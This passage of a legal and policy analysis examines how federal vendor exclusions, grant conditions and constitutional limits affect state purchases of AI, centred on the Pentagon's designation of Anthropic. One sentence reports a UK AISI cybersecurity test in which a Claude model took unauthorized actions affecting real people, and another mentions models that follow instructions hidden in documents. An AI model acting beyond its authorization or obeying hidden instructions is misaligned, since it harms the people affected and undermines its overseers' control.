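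The rule for contractors is much broader. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Prohibition on Contracting for Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Services or Equipment* bars agencies from buying the equipment and from contracting with those who use it. Stony Brook University's *Telecommunications Equip*, guidance from a public university in New York, warns that the ban on contractors applies whether or not the equipment is related to the federal contract. A state university could therefore lose federal contracts for using banned cameras in its parking garage.

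Hegseth's ban on business between military contractors and Anthropic would have worked in a similar way, but without a statute behind it.

Enforcement has been patchy even with a statute. Contractors certify their own compliance. Corrigan and colleagues found that the Army, the Air Force and the Drug Enforcement Administration all bought covered products after the ban took effect, in some cases reportedly through GSA's online store. Journalists and industry observers discovered the purchases, which the government had not disclosed.

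Grant recipients face a narrower limit than contractors. *Impact of Section 889's Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Equipment Prohibitions*, a guide from the law firm Taft, explains that recipients may not buy the equipment with federal grant or loan money but may still use it. A city police department can keep its Hikvision cameras without risking its federal grants, and section 889 would let it buy more with city money.

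### The grant rule

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) put this limit into 2 CFR 200.216, part of the government-wide rules on grants. Most of the changes in OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020) took effect that November, but this one took effect on August 13, two years after section 889 became law. According to Taft, the limit applied immediately to grants that states already held.

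The current rule, eCFR's *Prohibition on certain telecommunications and video surveillance equipment or services*, bars recipients from spending grant or loan money to buy the equipment or to sign, extend, or renew a contract for it. It also applies to a county or school district that receives part of a state's grant. Recipients certify compliance when they accept the money. The rule covers any system in which a listed product is a substantial or essential component, so an agency cannot avoid it by buying a security system from an American company that installs Hikvision cameras.

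OMB applies this rule even to programs it exempts from most related requirements. The scope section, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Applicability*, exempts Medicaid, foster care payments and the National School Lunch Program from nearly all the rules on setting up a grant, but not from section 200.216. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees Medicaid, adopted OMB's rules in full in its *Health and Human Services Adoption of the Uniform Administrative Requirements* (2024).

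Agencies have also repeated the ban in their own instructions. In *Prohibition on Federal Funding of Certain Telecommunication & Video Surveillance Services* (2020), the HHS Office of Inspector General told the directors of state Medicaid fraud units how to comply. NIH's *Prohibition on Certain Telecommunications and Video Surveillance Equipment or Services* applies the ban to medical research grants, and the Election Assistance Commission applies it to its own grant recipients.

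### What state and local governments bought

Corrigan and colleagues searched the records of GovSpend, a company that tracks government purchasing, to see how much of the restricted equipment state and local governments were still buying. Their search for the names of the five companies returned 10,028 items. They removed 2,170, mostly accessories and repairs that the federal ban does not cover, and grouped the rest into 5,680 purchase orders.

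Between 2015 and 2021, at least 1,681 state and local bodies bought the equipment, for a total of about $45.2 million. Every state except Vermont had at least one buyer. The orders included smartphones, surveillance cameras, temperature scanners, handheld radios and network equipment. Low prices were a large part of the appeal. A basic Hikvision dome camera cost about $90, less than half as much as comparable cameras from Canada, Japan or South Korea.

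| Type of buyer | Number of buyers | Purchase orders | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public schools | 938 | 3,693 | $20.3 million |
| Local governments | 482 | 1,171 | $6.4 million |
| State universities and colleges | 161 | 590 | $17.2 million |
| State government agencies | 49 | 124 | $0.6 million |
| Utilities, hospitals, transit and courts | 51 | 102 | $0.6 million |

One public university in Michigan spent $15.1 million on Huawei network equipment and support, a third of the total. About half the buyers made only one purchase. State agencies other than universities placed only about 2 percent of the orders, so a state ban covering only those agencies would have missed nearly all of these purchases.

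The true total was probably higher, because GovSpend does not cover every government and a search for five company names would miss cameras that Dahua makes for other brands. Orders fell from 1,139 in 2018 to 632 in 2021. Section 889 may have discouraged buyers, but the pandemic also closed many schools, the largest group of buyers, in 2020, and the study can't separate the two causes.

In October 2022, only five states had their own security restrictions on buying foreign technology. Vermont's chief information officer had banned products from the five companies and Kaspersky in 2019, and told agencies to begin phasing out the ones they had within 90 days. Louisiana banned state agencies and publicly funded schools from buying anything covered by section 889. Texas and Georgia restricted sellers instead of products, which Corrigan and colleagues considered a serious loophole. A Texas agency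 could not buy a Hikvision camera for critical infrastructure directly from Hikvision, but could buy the same camera from a local dealer. Most of the purchases in the study went through such dealers.

Florida adopted the broadest rule, in an executive order that September. One provision barred state agencies from using technology that "any federal agency has prohibited" because of national security concerns. Corrigan and colleagues recommended this wording to other states because it follows federal decisions automatically and spares state officials from assessing threats themselves.

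The Anthropic dispute shows a problem with that advice. Florida's clause, read alone, is not limited to foreign products, so the Pentagon's designation could arguably keep Claude out of Florida agencies even though no federal rule does. Florida officials could reply that the order is about foreign technology, or that the Pentagon excluded a vendor from its own purchases without prohibiting the product. A state that copies the clause would benefit from specifying which federal decisions it covers, especially when federal courts disagree about a decision, as they do about Anthropic.

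States have become much more active since the study, for example by restricting TikTok and DeepSeek. Federal equipment restrictions have also grown, mainly through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

### The FCC's Covered List

Under the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, the FCC keeps a Covered List of communications equipment and services that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. A national security agency, such as the Pentagon, determines what poses that risk, and the FCC must carry out the determination.

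At first, a listing limited how federal money could be spent. Companies and public bodies that receive FCC subsidies may not spend them on listed equipment. Congress also provided about $1.9 billion to help small telecom companies replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, but the first applicants asked for $5.6 billion.

When Corrigan and colleagues wrote, the FCC was still considering a stronger measure, denying authorization to listed equipment. It has since adopted rules that do this. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains that most electronic devices need FCC authorization before anyone may import, market or sell them in the United States. The rules do not order states to do anything, but a state cannot find a lawful seller for a listed device that lacks authorization, whether it pays with federal or state money. Devices authorized before they were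 listed can usually stay on sale, but new models need new authorization.

For several years the list consisted of named companies, starting with the five in section 889. Since December 2025, the FCC has also listed whole categories of foreign-made products, whoever makes them. An FCC notice (2026) gives the dates and exceptions as of August 20.

| Date | Addition | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
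| December 22, 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical components | Drones on a Pentagon-approved list, drones that count as American-made, and toy drones |
| March 23, 2026 | Foreign-made routers | Models approved by the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security |
| July 7, 2026 | International telecom services from Digitalsystem Technology | None |
| July 28, 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters, which convert current from sources such as solar panels for the electric grid | Models that qualify for a clean energy manufacturing tax credit or count as American-made, and approved models |
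| July 28, 2026 | Foreign-made advanced robots | Models approved by the Pentagon |

The exceptions have changed quickly. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Covered List Updated to Include Certain Drones and Related Components* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the FCC exempted drones on the Pentagon's approved list until January 2027. The FCC later extended the exemption to January 2028. Some exceptions also serve industrial policy. Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that a manufacturer seeking approval must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States.

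The FCC has extended the list to parts. Since October 13, 2026, it has refused to authorize devices containing certain processing components from a listed company, if that company could not get authorization for the finished device. Within about two weeks, it had barred two products because they contained components from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary. A state purchasing office probably cannot check for such parts itself, so the federal rule can exclude devices that a state ban could not.

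The list would be much less effective against an AI model, because software needs no radio authorization. The FCC listed Kaspersky's security products in March 2022, but the company could still sell them to states until the Commerce Department banned the sales in 2024. Listing a Chinese chatbot would similarly limit the use of FCC subsidies but leave the chatbot on the market. The FCC could still keep out AI that comes inside a device, such as a foreign-made robot or drone.

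### A state health agency's three budgets

Suppose the Pentagon has excluded an American AI vendor under section 4713, which covers the Pentagon's own purchases. A state health agency wants to buy three of the vendor's products under separate contracts, for a total of $1.2 million. A chatbot that answers questions about clinic licenses will cost $400,000, all from state taxes. A system that helps staff process Medicaid claims will cost $600,000, and the federal government will pay half, the usual rate for Medicaid administration. A tool for planning how to respond to biological attacks will cost $200,000, all from a federal homeland security grant.

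The designation would not block any of these purchases. The agency would spend $700,000 of state money and $500,000 of federal money, as long as its grant terms did not exclude the vendor.

If Congress added the vendor to a rule like section 200.216, the license chatbot would be unaffected, but the agency could no longer use federal money for the other two products. The agency would have a weak argument that its own half of the Medicaid budget had paid for the AI system, because Medicaid reimburses a share of each eligible cost, and including the contract in a claim would put federal money into it. The agency would have to leave the whole $600,000 out of its claim or choose another vendor.

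A rule modeled on section 889's treatment of contractors would be far harsher, because any agency that used the vendor anywhere would be ineligible for federal money.

| | Section 4713 designation only | Ban on spending grant money | Ban on any use by grant recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| License chatbot, $400,000 | State pays $400,000 | State pays $400,000 | Agency must drop it or lose its grants |
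| Medicaid system, $600,000 | State pays $300,000 | State pays $600,000 | Agency must drop it or lose its grants |
| Planning tool, $200,000 | State pays nothing | State pays $200,000 | Agency must drop it or lose its grants |
| Cost to the state of keeping the vendor | $700,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million plus the lost grants |

The state can keep the vendor under a ban on spending by finding another $500,000. If the ban covered use, keeping the vendor for a licensing chatbot would put all of the state's Medicaid funding at risk, and constitutional limits on funding conditions would matter.

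If the agency had already paid for a three-year Medicaid license when the spending ban took effect, the wording of section 200.216 would let it keep using the product but not renew the license with grant money. Shared purchases would be more complicated. Many states buy one software license for all their departments and charge federal programs a share of the cost as overhead. The state would have to remove the vendor's product from those charges, even if only a few Medicaid employees used it.

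Section 889 can already affect purchases of AI systems that use cameras. If the agency used the homeland security grant for software that monitors hospital entrances through new Hikvision cameras, the grant rule would bar the whole system, even if an American company with no federal exclusion wrote the software. The agency could still buy the same software with other cameras.

### Whether grants exclude any AI vendor

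A section 4713 designation does not create a condition on grants, because awarding a grant is not a purchase. Congress had written a separate limit on grants into section 889 four months before it enacted section 4713 in December 2018, so it knew how to restrict grants but applied section 4713 only to purchases.

Officials could not easily extend section 200.216 to cover Anthropic either. The defense secretary can add a company only if it supplies telecom or video products and has ties to the Chinese government. DeepSeek might have such ties, but a chatbot is hard to describe as telecom equipment. On August 6, 2026, five months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the rule still named no AI vendor.

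An agency could instead try to add an exclusion to the terms of its own grants. The Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026) ranks such terms below the statute that created the program and below federal regulations, so the agency would need authority to impose the exclusion. A state should still read the terms of each award before charging an excluded vendor's product to it, because an invalid term can delay payment until a court removes the term.

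Federal officials can also pressure a state without writing a rule about vendors. Where the law permits, current grant rules let an agency end an award that no longer serves the agency's priorities. The second Trump administration has often cited such terms when ending grants worth billions of dollars. An official who objected to a state's use of Claude could try the same approach with a homeland security grant. It would be much harder with Medicaid, because federal law entitles states to reimbursement for eligible costs. If the official was carrying out President Trump's February 27 order, Judge Lin's ruling against the agencies that followed it would help anyone challenging the grant's termination.

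OMB may soon give agencies more room. On May 29, 2026, it proposed a broad revision of the grant rules in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026). The law firm Feldesman's *OMB Announces Long-Awaited Substantial Changes to 2 C.F.R. Part 200* (2026) lists an extension of the "Huawei ban" to drones among the changes. Dorsey's *OMB Proposed Changes* describes another provision that would keep grant money out of agreements with entities that a foreign adversary controls, or that are affiliated with its military or intelligence services. That might stop a state from using a grant to buy from some Chinese AI companies, though it would not affect an American vendor.

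The proposed change to the termination rule matters more for a state that buys from an excluded American vendor. According to the Congressional Research Service, the change would let an agency end a grant whenever it decided that was in its interest, including when the grant did not serve "the national interest". An official who believed the Pentagon's assessment of Anthropic could cite that phrase to end a grant that a state had used to buy Claude, without showing that Claude endangered any federal system.

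Congress has delayed the revision. Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026) reports that a stopgap spending law, signed on September 2, bars OMB from issuing this rule or a substantially similar one through December 11, 2026. Unless Congress extends the freeze in its next spending bill, OMB can then finish the rule.

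## How far a national government can bind state and local buyers

Section 889 stops states only from spending federal grant money on the equipment it covers. The federal government would need a stronger tool to make every state drop a vendor that the Pentagon had excluded, even for purchases made with state taxes. Congress can usually override state law on national security, as Deeks and Eichensehr note, but overriding a state's law is different from giving the state an order.

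### A direct order to the states

In 1985 Congress required states to either regulate low-level radioactive waste as it directed or take ownership of it. The Supreme Court ruled in *New York v. United States* (1992) that Congress could not force that choice on them. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a federal gun law that made local police check handgun buyers' backgrounds until a national computer system was ready. Justice Scalia, writing for five justices, held that Congress could not avoid the 1992 ruling by giving its orders to a state's officers instead of its legislature. These decisions established the anti-commandeering rule, under which Congress may not order states to make or carry out policy.

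The Court applied the rule to prohibitions in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A federal law barred states from authorizing bets on sports, and New Jersey wanted to allow them at casinos and racetracks. Justice Samuel Alito saw no difference between ordering a legislature to pass a law and forbidding it to pass one. He explained that the rule protects liberty by dividing power, lets voters know which government to blame, and stops Congress from shifting the cost of its policies to the states.

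If Congress enacted a law that read "No state may buy from Anthropic," California would cite *Murphy*, because the prohibition would apply only to states. Drivers who waited longer at the Department of Motor Vehicles as a result might also blame the governor for Congress's choice.

Federal lawyers would have a serious counterargument that buying software isn't lawmaking. The sheriffs in *Printz* had to enforce federal law against private citizens, while a purchasing office manages the state's own affairs, which the Supreme Court has let Congress regulate. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), five justices held a public bus system to the same federal minimum wage and overtime rules as private employers, reasoning that states protect themselves mainly through their influence in Congress. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), a unanimous Court upheld federal limits on releasing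 personal information from driver's license records because Congress was regulating states as owners of databases, not requiring them to regulate their citizens.

Congress already tells some state agencies what to buy. Under a 1992 energy law, many state fleets must choose alternative fuel vehicles for three quarters of their new cars and light trucks.

However, the driver's license law also covers private companies that resell the records, and the energy law also covers companies that supply alternative fuels. The Court therefore did not have to decide in *Condon* whether Congress could have regulated states alone. In *Murphy*, Alito wrote that the anti-commandeering rule does not apply when Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both States and private actors engage." The Court relied on the same idea in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), when it upheld federal rules on the custody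 of Native American children that bound private parties as well as state agencies.

A ban that applied only to state purchases would not be evenhanded, and a court would probably strike it down. Congress could instead apply the ban to every large organization that holds medical records, public or private. A state hospital would then have to obey it for the same reason that a city bus system has to pay the minimum wage. But private hospitals would lobby against such a ban, and much of the states' protection comes from that opposition.

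Even if Congress passed a valid general ban on a product, it could not require state officials to enforce it. Under *Printz*, Congress could not make California's security officer inspect the software that cities buy. Under *Murphy*, it could not make Governor Newsom repeal the part of his order that requires reviews of federal designations. A valid ban would still override any guidance telling agencies that they could buy the product.

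### Rules for the vendor

Congress can avoid most of these limits by regulating the seller, as the Commerce Department did with Kaspersky in 2024. Alito wrote in *Murphy* that a federal law can displace state law only if it is best read as regulating private actors. A ban on a company's sales easily meets that test, and it prevents the company from lawfully selling to a state without ordering the state to do anything.

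A U.S. House of Representatives bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would create a new power of this kind for AI. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a developer's deployment of an advanced model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking service PRIA, the risk must be of a single incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The secretary could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final order for 90 days, renewable after a new finding.

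An order could apply to deployment to "particular persons or categories of persons," so the secretary could in theory stop a developer from serving public agencies while letting it keep its other customers. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly acted in concert with them. A state agency that reached the model through the developer's servers would lose access as soon as the developer complied. An agency running a downloaded copy on its own machines would no longer need the developer, and merely continuing to run the copy probably would not count as acting in concert.

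The bill would have been little use to Hegseth in his dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon complained that Claude might refuse a task, and a refusal would be hard to describe as an imminent catastrophe under the bill. Congress could pass a broader ban on a named American company, but the Constitution forbids bills of attainder, laws that punish someone without a trial. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit rejected Kaspersky's claim that Congress had passed one, because keeping the company's software off federal computers was a reasonable precaution. Congress would have more trouble defending a nationwide ban it passed because a company criticized the Pentagon.

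### Conditions on federal money

Congress can also offer states money on terms that it could not impose by command. The Supreme Court has limited those terms in three main cases.

The first, *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), concerned a Pennsylvania institution for people with intellectual disabilities. Congress had declared in a grant program that such people had a right to treatment in the least restrictive setting. The Court held that states taking the grants had not agreed to provide this, because Congress had not clearly made it a condition. A grant works much like a contract, and a state can't accept terms it doesn't know about.

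In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court let Congress withhold 5 percent of highway money from states that, like South Dakota, allowed people under 21 to buy alcohol. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote that a funding condition must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the federal program, and not require the state to violate the Constitution. The financial pressure also must not be coercive. Justice O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building highways.

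The Court first found a funding condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). Congress had told states to extend Medicaid to more people or risk losing all their existing Medicaid money. Seven justices held that this left states no real choice. The Medicaid threat put over 10 percent of an average state's budget at risk, while South Dakota had faced a loss of less than half of one percent of its budget in *South Dakota v. Dole*.

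A rule against spending a grant on a particular vendor easily satisfies all these limits, as section 889's grant limit shows. The rule is clear, it concerns the grant itself, and a state loses no federal money if it buys the product with its own funds. A state that had to drop a vendor everywhere or lose Medicaid would have a strong coercion claim, especially if its only use of the vendor was a chatbot for clinic licenses. Congress could probably withhold 5 percent of homeland security grants from states that run an excluded product on networks connected to federal ones, because the grant's purpose would match the danger. If Congress withheld highway money instead, O'Connor's objection would be much stronger than it was in *Dole*.

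*Pennhurst* would make it difficult to use existing grants to bind states. A state that had made a general promise to follow federal law would not know from that promise that a Pentagon decision about the Pentagon's own purchases now applied to its health department. A condition covering "any vendor that a federal agency designates" would be clearer, but the state would be accepting a list that federal officials could lengthen after it had taken the money. Congress avoided much of this difficulty in Section 889 by naming five companies and giving grant recipients two years' notice.

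### What a president can do alone

A president has fewer options without Congress. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States should reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexicans whom police had not told of their right to contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply. Texas refused to do so for José Medellín, whom it had sentenced to death for murder. The Supreme Court ruled for Texas, six to three, in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

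In *Medellín v. Texas*, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the Court that a president's power to displace state law must come from Congress or the Constitution. The treaties behind the International Court of Justice's ruling did not make it enforceable in American courts, and President George W. Bush could not make it enforceable by memorandum. Federal lawyers relied on *Garamendi*, but Roberts limited those cases to the settlement of claims between Americans and foreign governments, a practice Congress had long accepted. A president who told California to stop buying Claude would lack even the treaty obligation and the interest in relations with Mexico that Bush had, because the dispute is with a company in San Francisco.

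Presidents also cannot impose their own conditions on federal grants. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that Congress must authorize any condition, and that the condition must be related to the program and clear enough for states to make an informed choice. In a 2018 ruling that binds federal judges in California, the Ninth Circuit enforced this limit, holding that President Trump could not withhold grants from cities that declined to help with immigration enforcement.

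### The December 2025 order

Trump nevertheless used litigation and funding against state AI laws. His order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the commerce secretary to publish a list of "onerous" ones within 90 days. States with laws on the list would lose some money from a federal broadband program, to the extent the law allowed. Other agencies were to consider whether they could withhold discretionary grants from states with conflicting AI laws unless those states agreed not to enforce them.

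The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026. The list was due on March 11, but the Commerce Department had not released it by late March, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026).

In Section 8 of the order, Trump also asked two of his advisers to draft a proposal for Congress to preempt conflicting state laws, but told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful ones on "State government procurement and use of AI." The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concludes from this exception, and a similar one in the later White House framework, that state laws on police use of AI are not vulnerable to challenge by the administration.

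The exception restricts only what the advisers may propose to Congress. It does not appear in the sections on the task force, the Commerce Department's list or the funding conditions, so a state purchasing law could still attract a lawsuit or a threat to a grant. The better reason for confidence is that the order does not change the law a court would apply, so a challenge to a purchasing rule would still depend on cases such as *South-Central Timber* and *Gould*.

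Trump's order would affect the two halves of California's order differently. It directed the commerce secretary to identify state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or compel developers to disclose information unlawfully, and Trump's main example of a bad law was Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Newsom's proposed certifications, in which vendors would explain their safeguards against harmful bias, are an obvious target, but his review of federal designations is not, because it removes an obstacle to buying American AI. Trump's order also allowed the secretary to list state laws that promote AI innovation, and a state rule that kept agencies supplied with Claude could arguably qualify.

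### The White House framework and the bills in Congress

The advisers' work became the White House's four-page legislative framework of March 2026, which also exempts state purchasing from preemption. The Policing Project quotes its recommendation that Congress not preempt requirements governing "a state's own use of AI, whether through procurement or services they provide," including policing and public education.

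Parts of the framework conflict with that exception. DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the framework would stop states from regulating AI development, because of the "key foreign policy and national security implications," and from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. A vendor could use the limit on penalties to challenge a state purchasing rule about its other customers. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* describes the framework's categories as broad and predicts that states will challenge any law that adopts them.

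Congress had already rejected at least two attempts to suspend state AI laws, one of them through conditions on federal funds. Lawmakers have since written narrower bills. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The next month they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which contains the emergency power over dangerous models.

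| Proposal | Status | State laws it would displace | Treatment of state purchasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Nonbinding, March 20, 2026 | AI laws that impose undue burdens, including rules on AI development | Leaves it to the states |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Leaves rules on the use of AI to the states |
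| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026 | New duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Lets states set procurement rules for their own use |

The June draft's wording comes from eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, and the FRONTIER Act's treatment of procurement comes from PRIA. Under the June draft, a state that refused models with poor security would be regulating use, but one that bought only from companies that trained all their models in a prescribed way would come close to regulating development. The vendor could argue that the state was using a purchasing rule to do so.

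These exceptions protect a state only from the bill that contains them. They don't authorize state purchases the way Congress authorized divestment from Sudan, so a court could still consider whether a looser state rule obstructs the defense procurement statutes. The Commerce Department could also stop a developer from supplying a dangerous model to anyone, including a state, even if the state's procurement rules allowed the purchase.

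Other proposals differ more widely. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would displace state AI laws only where they conflict with its protections. A House Democratic bill, the GUARDRAILS Act, would repeal Trump's December order. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The override's effect on state purchasing would depend on whether the senators copied the House exceptions.

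The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of September. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

### The United Kingdom's debarment list

The UK Parliament faces no anti-commandeering rule, so it can tell local councils what to buy. The Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, sets common purchasing rules for government departments, councils, the health service and many utilities in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. A minister can investigate a supplier and put it on a public debarment list, and the supplier can appeal to a court.

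Some grounds for listing are mandatory and require every buyer under the Act to turn the supplier away, while others leave the decision to each buyer. If a supplier threatens national security, ministers can bar it from particular kinds of contract and leave it free to compete for others. They could keep an AI company out of police networks, for example, without stopping a council from using its chatbot to answer questions about trash collection. This is more precise than an American designation in one respect, because the minister has to consider which public buyers face the danger.

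Ministers also limit councils' power to set stricter rules. A council that decides for itself that a bidder threatens national security must notify a minister and get the minister's agreement before excluding it on that ground. Texas could ban DeepSeek from state devices without anyone's permission, but an English council that wanted to keep DeepSeek out would have to persuade a minister or rely on ordinary requirements, such as rules about where a supplier stores data.

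The list still leaves much uncovered. Scotland kept its own procurement law for its devolved bodies, so a minister in London cannot use the list to bind a Scottish council in the same way. Most of the Act's rules apply only to larger contracts, roughly £200,000 or more for a council buying goods or services, and many AI subscriptions cost much less. If a supplier becomes excluded, a council with an existing contract gains the right to end it but is not automatically required to. The Act also does not cover the free chatbots that employees use without a contract.

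### Australia's power to cancel state agreements

Australia's Foreign Relations (State and Territory Arrangements) Act 2020 gives the national government more direct power over the states. State and territory governments, local councils and public universities must notify the foreign minister of their agreements with foreign governments and certain related bodies, and must get advance approval for the most important ones. The minister can cancel an agreement that would harm Australia's foreign relations or conflict with its foreign policy, even if that policy is unpublished or unwritten.

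In April 2021 Australia's foreign minister, Marise Payne, canceled four agreements made by the state of Victoria. Two concerned China's Belt and Road infrastructure program, and the others were old education agreements with Iran and Syria. She needed only to sign a decision, whereas an American president would have to rely on the foreign affairs cases or on an act of Congress.

But the law is about diplomacy, and it does not generally cover contracts with foreign companies that operate commercially, even if a foreign government owns them. A state could therefore buy a Chinese company's AI model without notifying the minister, unless it did so to carry out an agreement with a foreign government. A purchase from an American company such as Anthropic would be even further outside the law's scope. When Australia's national government banned DeepSeek from its own systems in February 2025, the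 ban bound only national agencies, and several states then adopted their own bans.

Australian courts also limit what the national parliament can do to the states. In 1945, parliament barred private banks from serving states or local councils without the federal treasurer's consent, which would have pushed their business toward the government's own bank. The provision was meant to control state and local governments by regulating their banks. Melbourne's city council sued, and the High Court struck the provision down in *Melbourne Corporation v. Commonwealth* (1947) because it singled out the states and interfered with their ability to govern. American courts have not settled whether Congress could forbid a company to sell AI to states while letting it sell to everyone else. A state challenging such a law would make much the same argument as Melbourne did.

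## Whether differing vendor rules help or harm safety and security

States have considerable legal room to disagree with the federal government about vendors, but doing so can make them less safe. A state that keeps buying from an excluded vendor may be avoiding a federal mistake or ignoring a valid warning. Purchasing officers often can't tell which from the designation alone, because federal officials can use the same label for very different problems.

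### Three things a designation can mean

A designation can rest on a technical flaw in the product, such as a program that leaks data or an AI model that obeys instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs of a cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Other testers with access to the product can check such a finding by repeating the test.

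Foreign control is a different worry, because a foreign government could order a company to misuse a product even if it works perfectly. Croxton (2026) noted in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the supply chain risk label usually goes to companies suspected of foreign ties. Evidence of those ties comes from ownership records, foreign law and secret intelligence. Testing the software may find nothing, because nobody has misused it yet.

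The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was mainly a dispute over terms of use, in which the vendor openly forbids something the buyer wants to do. Such a refusal endangers only buyers that need the forbidden use.

Since the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the "supply chain risk" label can cover both honest license terms and hostile conduct, as CCIA objects. A county purchasing officer who sees only that label can't tell whether the problem is spyware or a contract clause.

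### Benefits of letting states differ

If every state copied federal exclusions automatically, one federal mistake could shut a vendor out of the whole public market. Judge Lin's August ruling treated the section 3252 designation as "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). An agency that dropped Claude in March would have paid to replace it for reasons a court later considered a pretext, an expense California's agencies avoided.

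Newsom's order seems to have had little to do with this. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer, told Politico that the designation "just didn't come up" in the contract negotiations (The Next Web, *California gives all state agencies access to Claude at half price*, 2026). California does not appear to have published a review of any designation. Anthropic's lawsuits exposed the weaknesses in the Pentagon's case, and the state only declined to add to the damage. A state can also misjudge a designation, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the one under section 4713.

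Deeks and Eichensehr argue more broadly that disagreement from states can improve federal decisions. They worry about groupthink, in which officials who agree on a goal stop examining other ways to reach it. A dissenting state can make federal officials explain themselves, or prompt members of Congress to ask questions. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, the governors of New York and New Jersey refused to let the Soviet foreign minister's plane land at Kennedy Airport. The State Department complained, but backed down when the White House sided with the governors.

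That example involves governors who wanted to be tougher than the State Department, and Deeks and Eichensehr acknowledge that states have mostly reinforced federal policy toward China and Russia instead of questioning it. There is little evidence yet of a state persuading the federal government to drop an unjustified restriction. Federal officials can also ignore a state review, since no statute requires them to answer one. A review would probably have more influence if judges and congressional committees could read it.

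State officials can also help show the harm an exclusion causes, because they see the economic effects of federal security measures up close. Deeks and Eichensehr suggest that these officials could report problems privately, avoiding a public quarrel that foreign governments might exploit. Exclusions can also harm security. Limits on foreign-made drones weakened the Interior Department's emergency operations, according to *Make Foreign Adversary Bills Smarter*, a commentary from ITIF, a Washington technology think tank.

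If some states kept an excluded AI product while others replaced it, officials could compare the states' costs and numbers of security incidents. The comparison would be rough because states differ in many other ways, and it could not measure a risk that arises only in military work.

Differing rules can also help vendors that restrict dangerous uses. The Pentagon has pressed AI companies to accept "any lawful use", and a company that refuses needs other customers. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), four trade groups warned that companies would reconsider selling to the government if officials could turn a contract dispute into a security finding. Their members had spent weeks trying to determine whether they had to rebuild products that contained work done with Claude. The groups represent vendors and so have an interest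 in weaker penalties, but the uncertainty they described was real.

State purchases probably make only a modest difference to such a company, because it can also sell to private customers. Differing rules keep a market open to whichever vendors a state prefers, and those will not necessarily be the careful ones. One governor could refuse a vendor because it bars the use of its products for surveillance, and another could protect a careless vendor because it employs many people in the state.

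Stricter state rules have a better record, and they can fill gaps in federal protection. In 2023 the city of Grand Forks, North Dakota, canceled a Chinese company's plan for an agricultural plant near a military base. The federal panel that reviews foreign investment had decided it had no jurisdiction, although the Air Force considered the project a significant threat. Federal officials later changed the rules so the panel could review similar purchases. Florida and Nebraska began keeping TikTok off government devices in August 2020, more than two years before Congress did the same for federal devices.

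Stricter rules can also fail to reduce the danger they target. ITIF criticizes a wave of state bills against contractors with links to foreign adversaries. Some would penalize an office furniture supplier in Georgia for selling chairs made in China, although the chairs pose no real security risk. A state that replaced its Lenovo laptops with ones from the Taiwanese company ASUS would still buy computers assembled in China. ITIF would instead require vendors to verify where critical technology comes from, and penalize those that don't.

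### Costs of letting states differ

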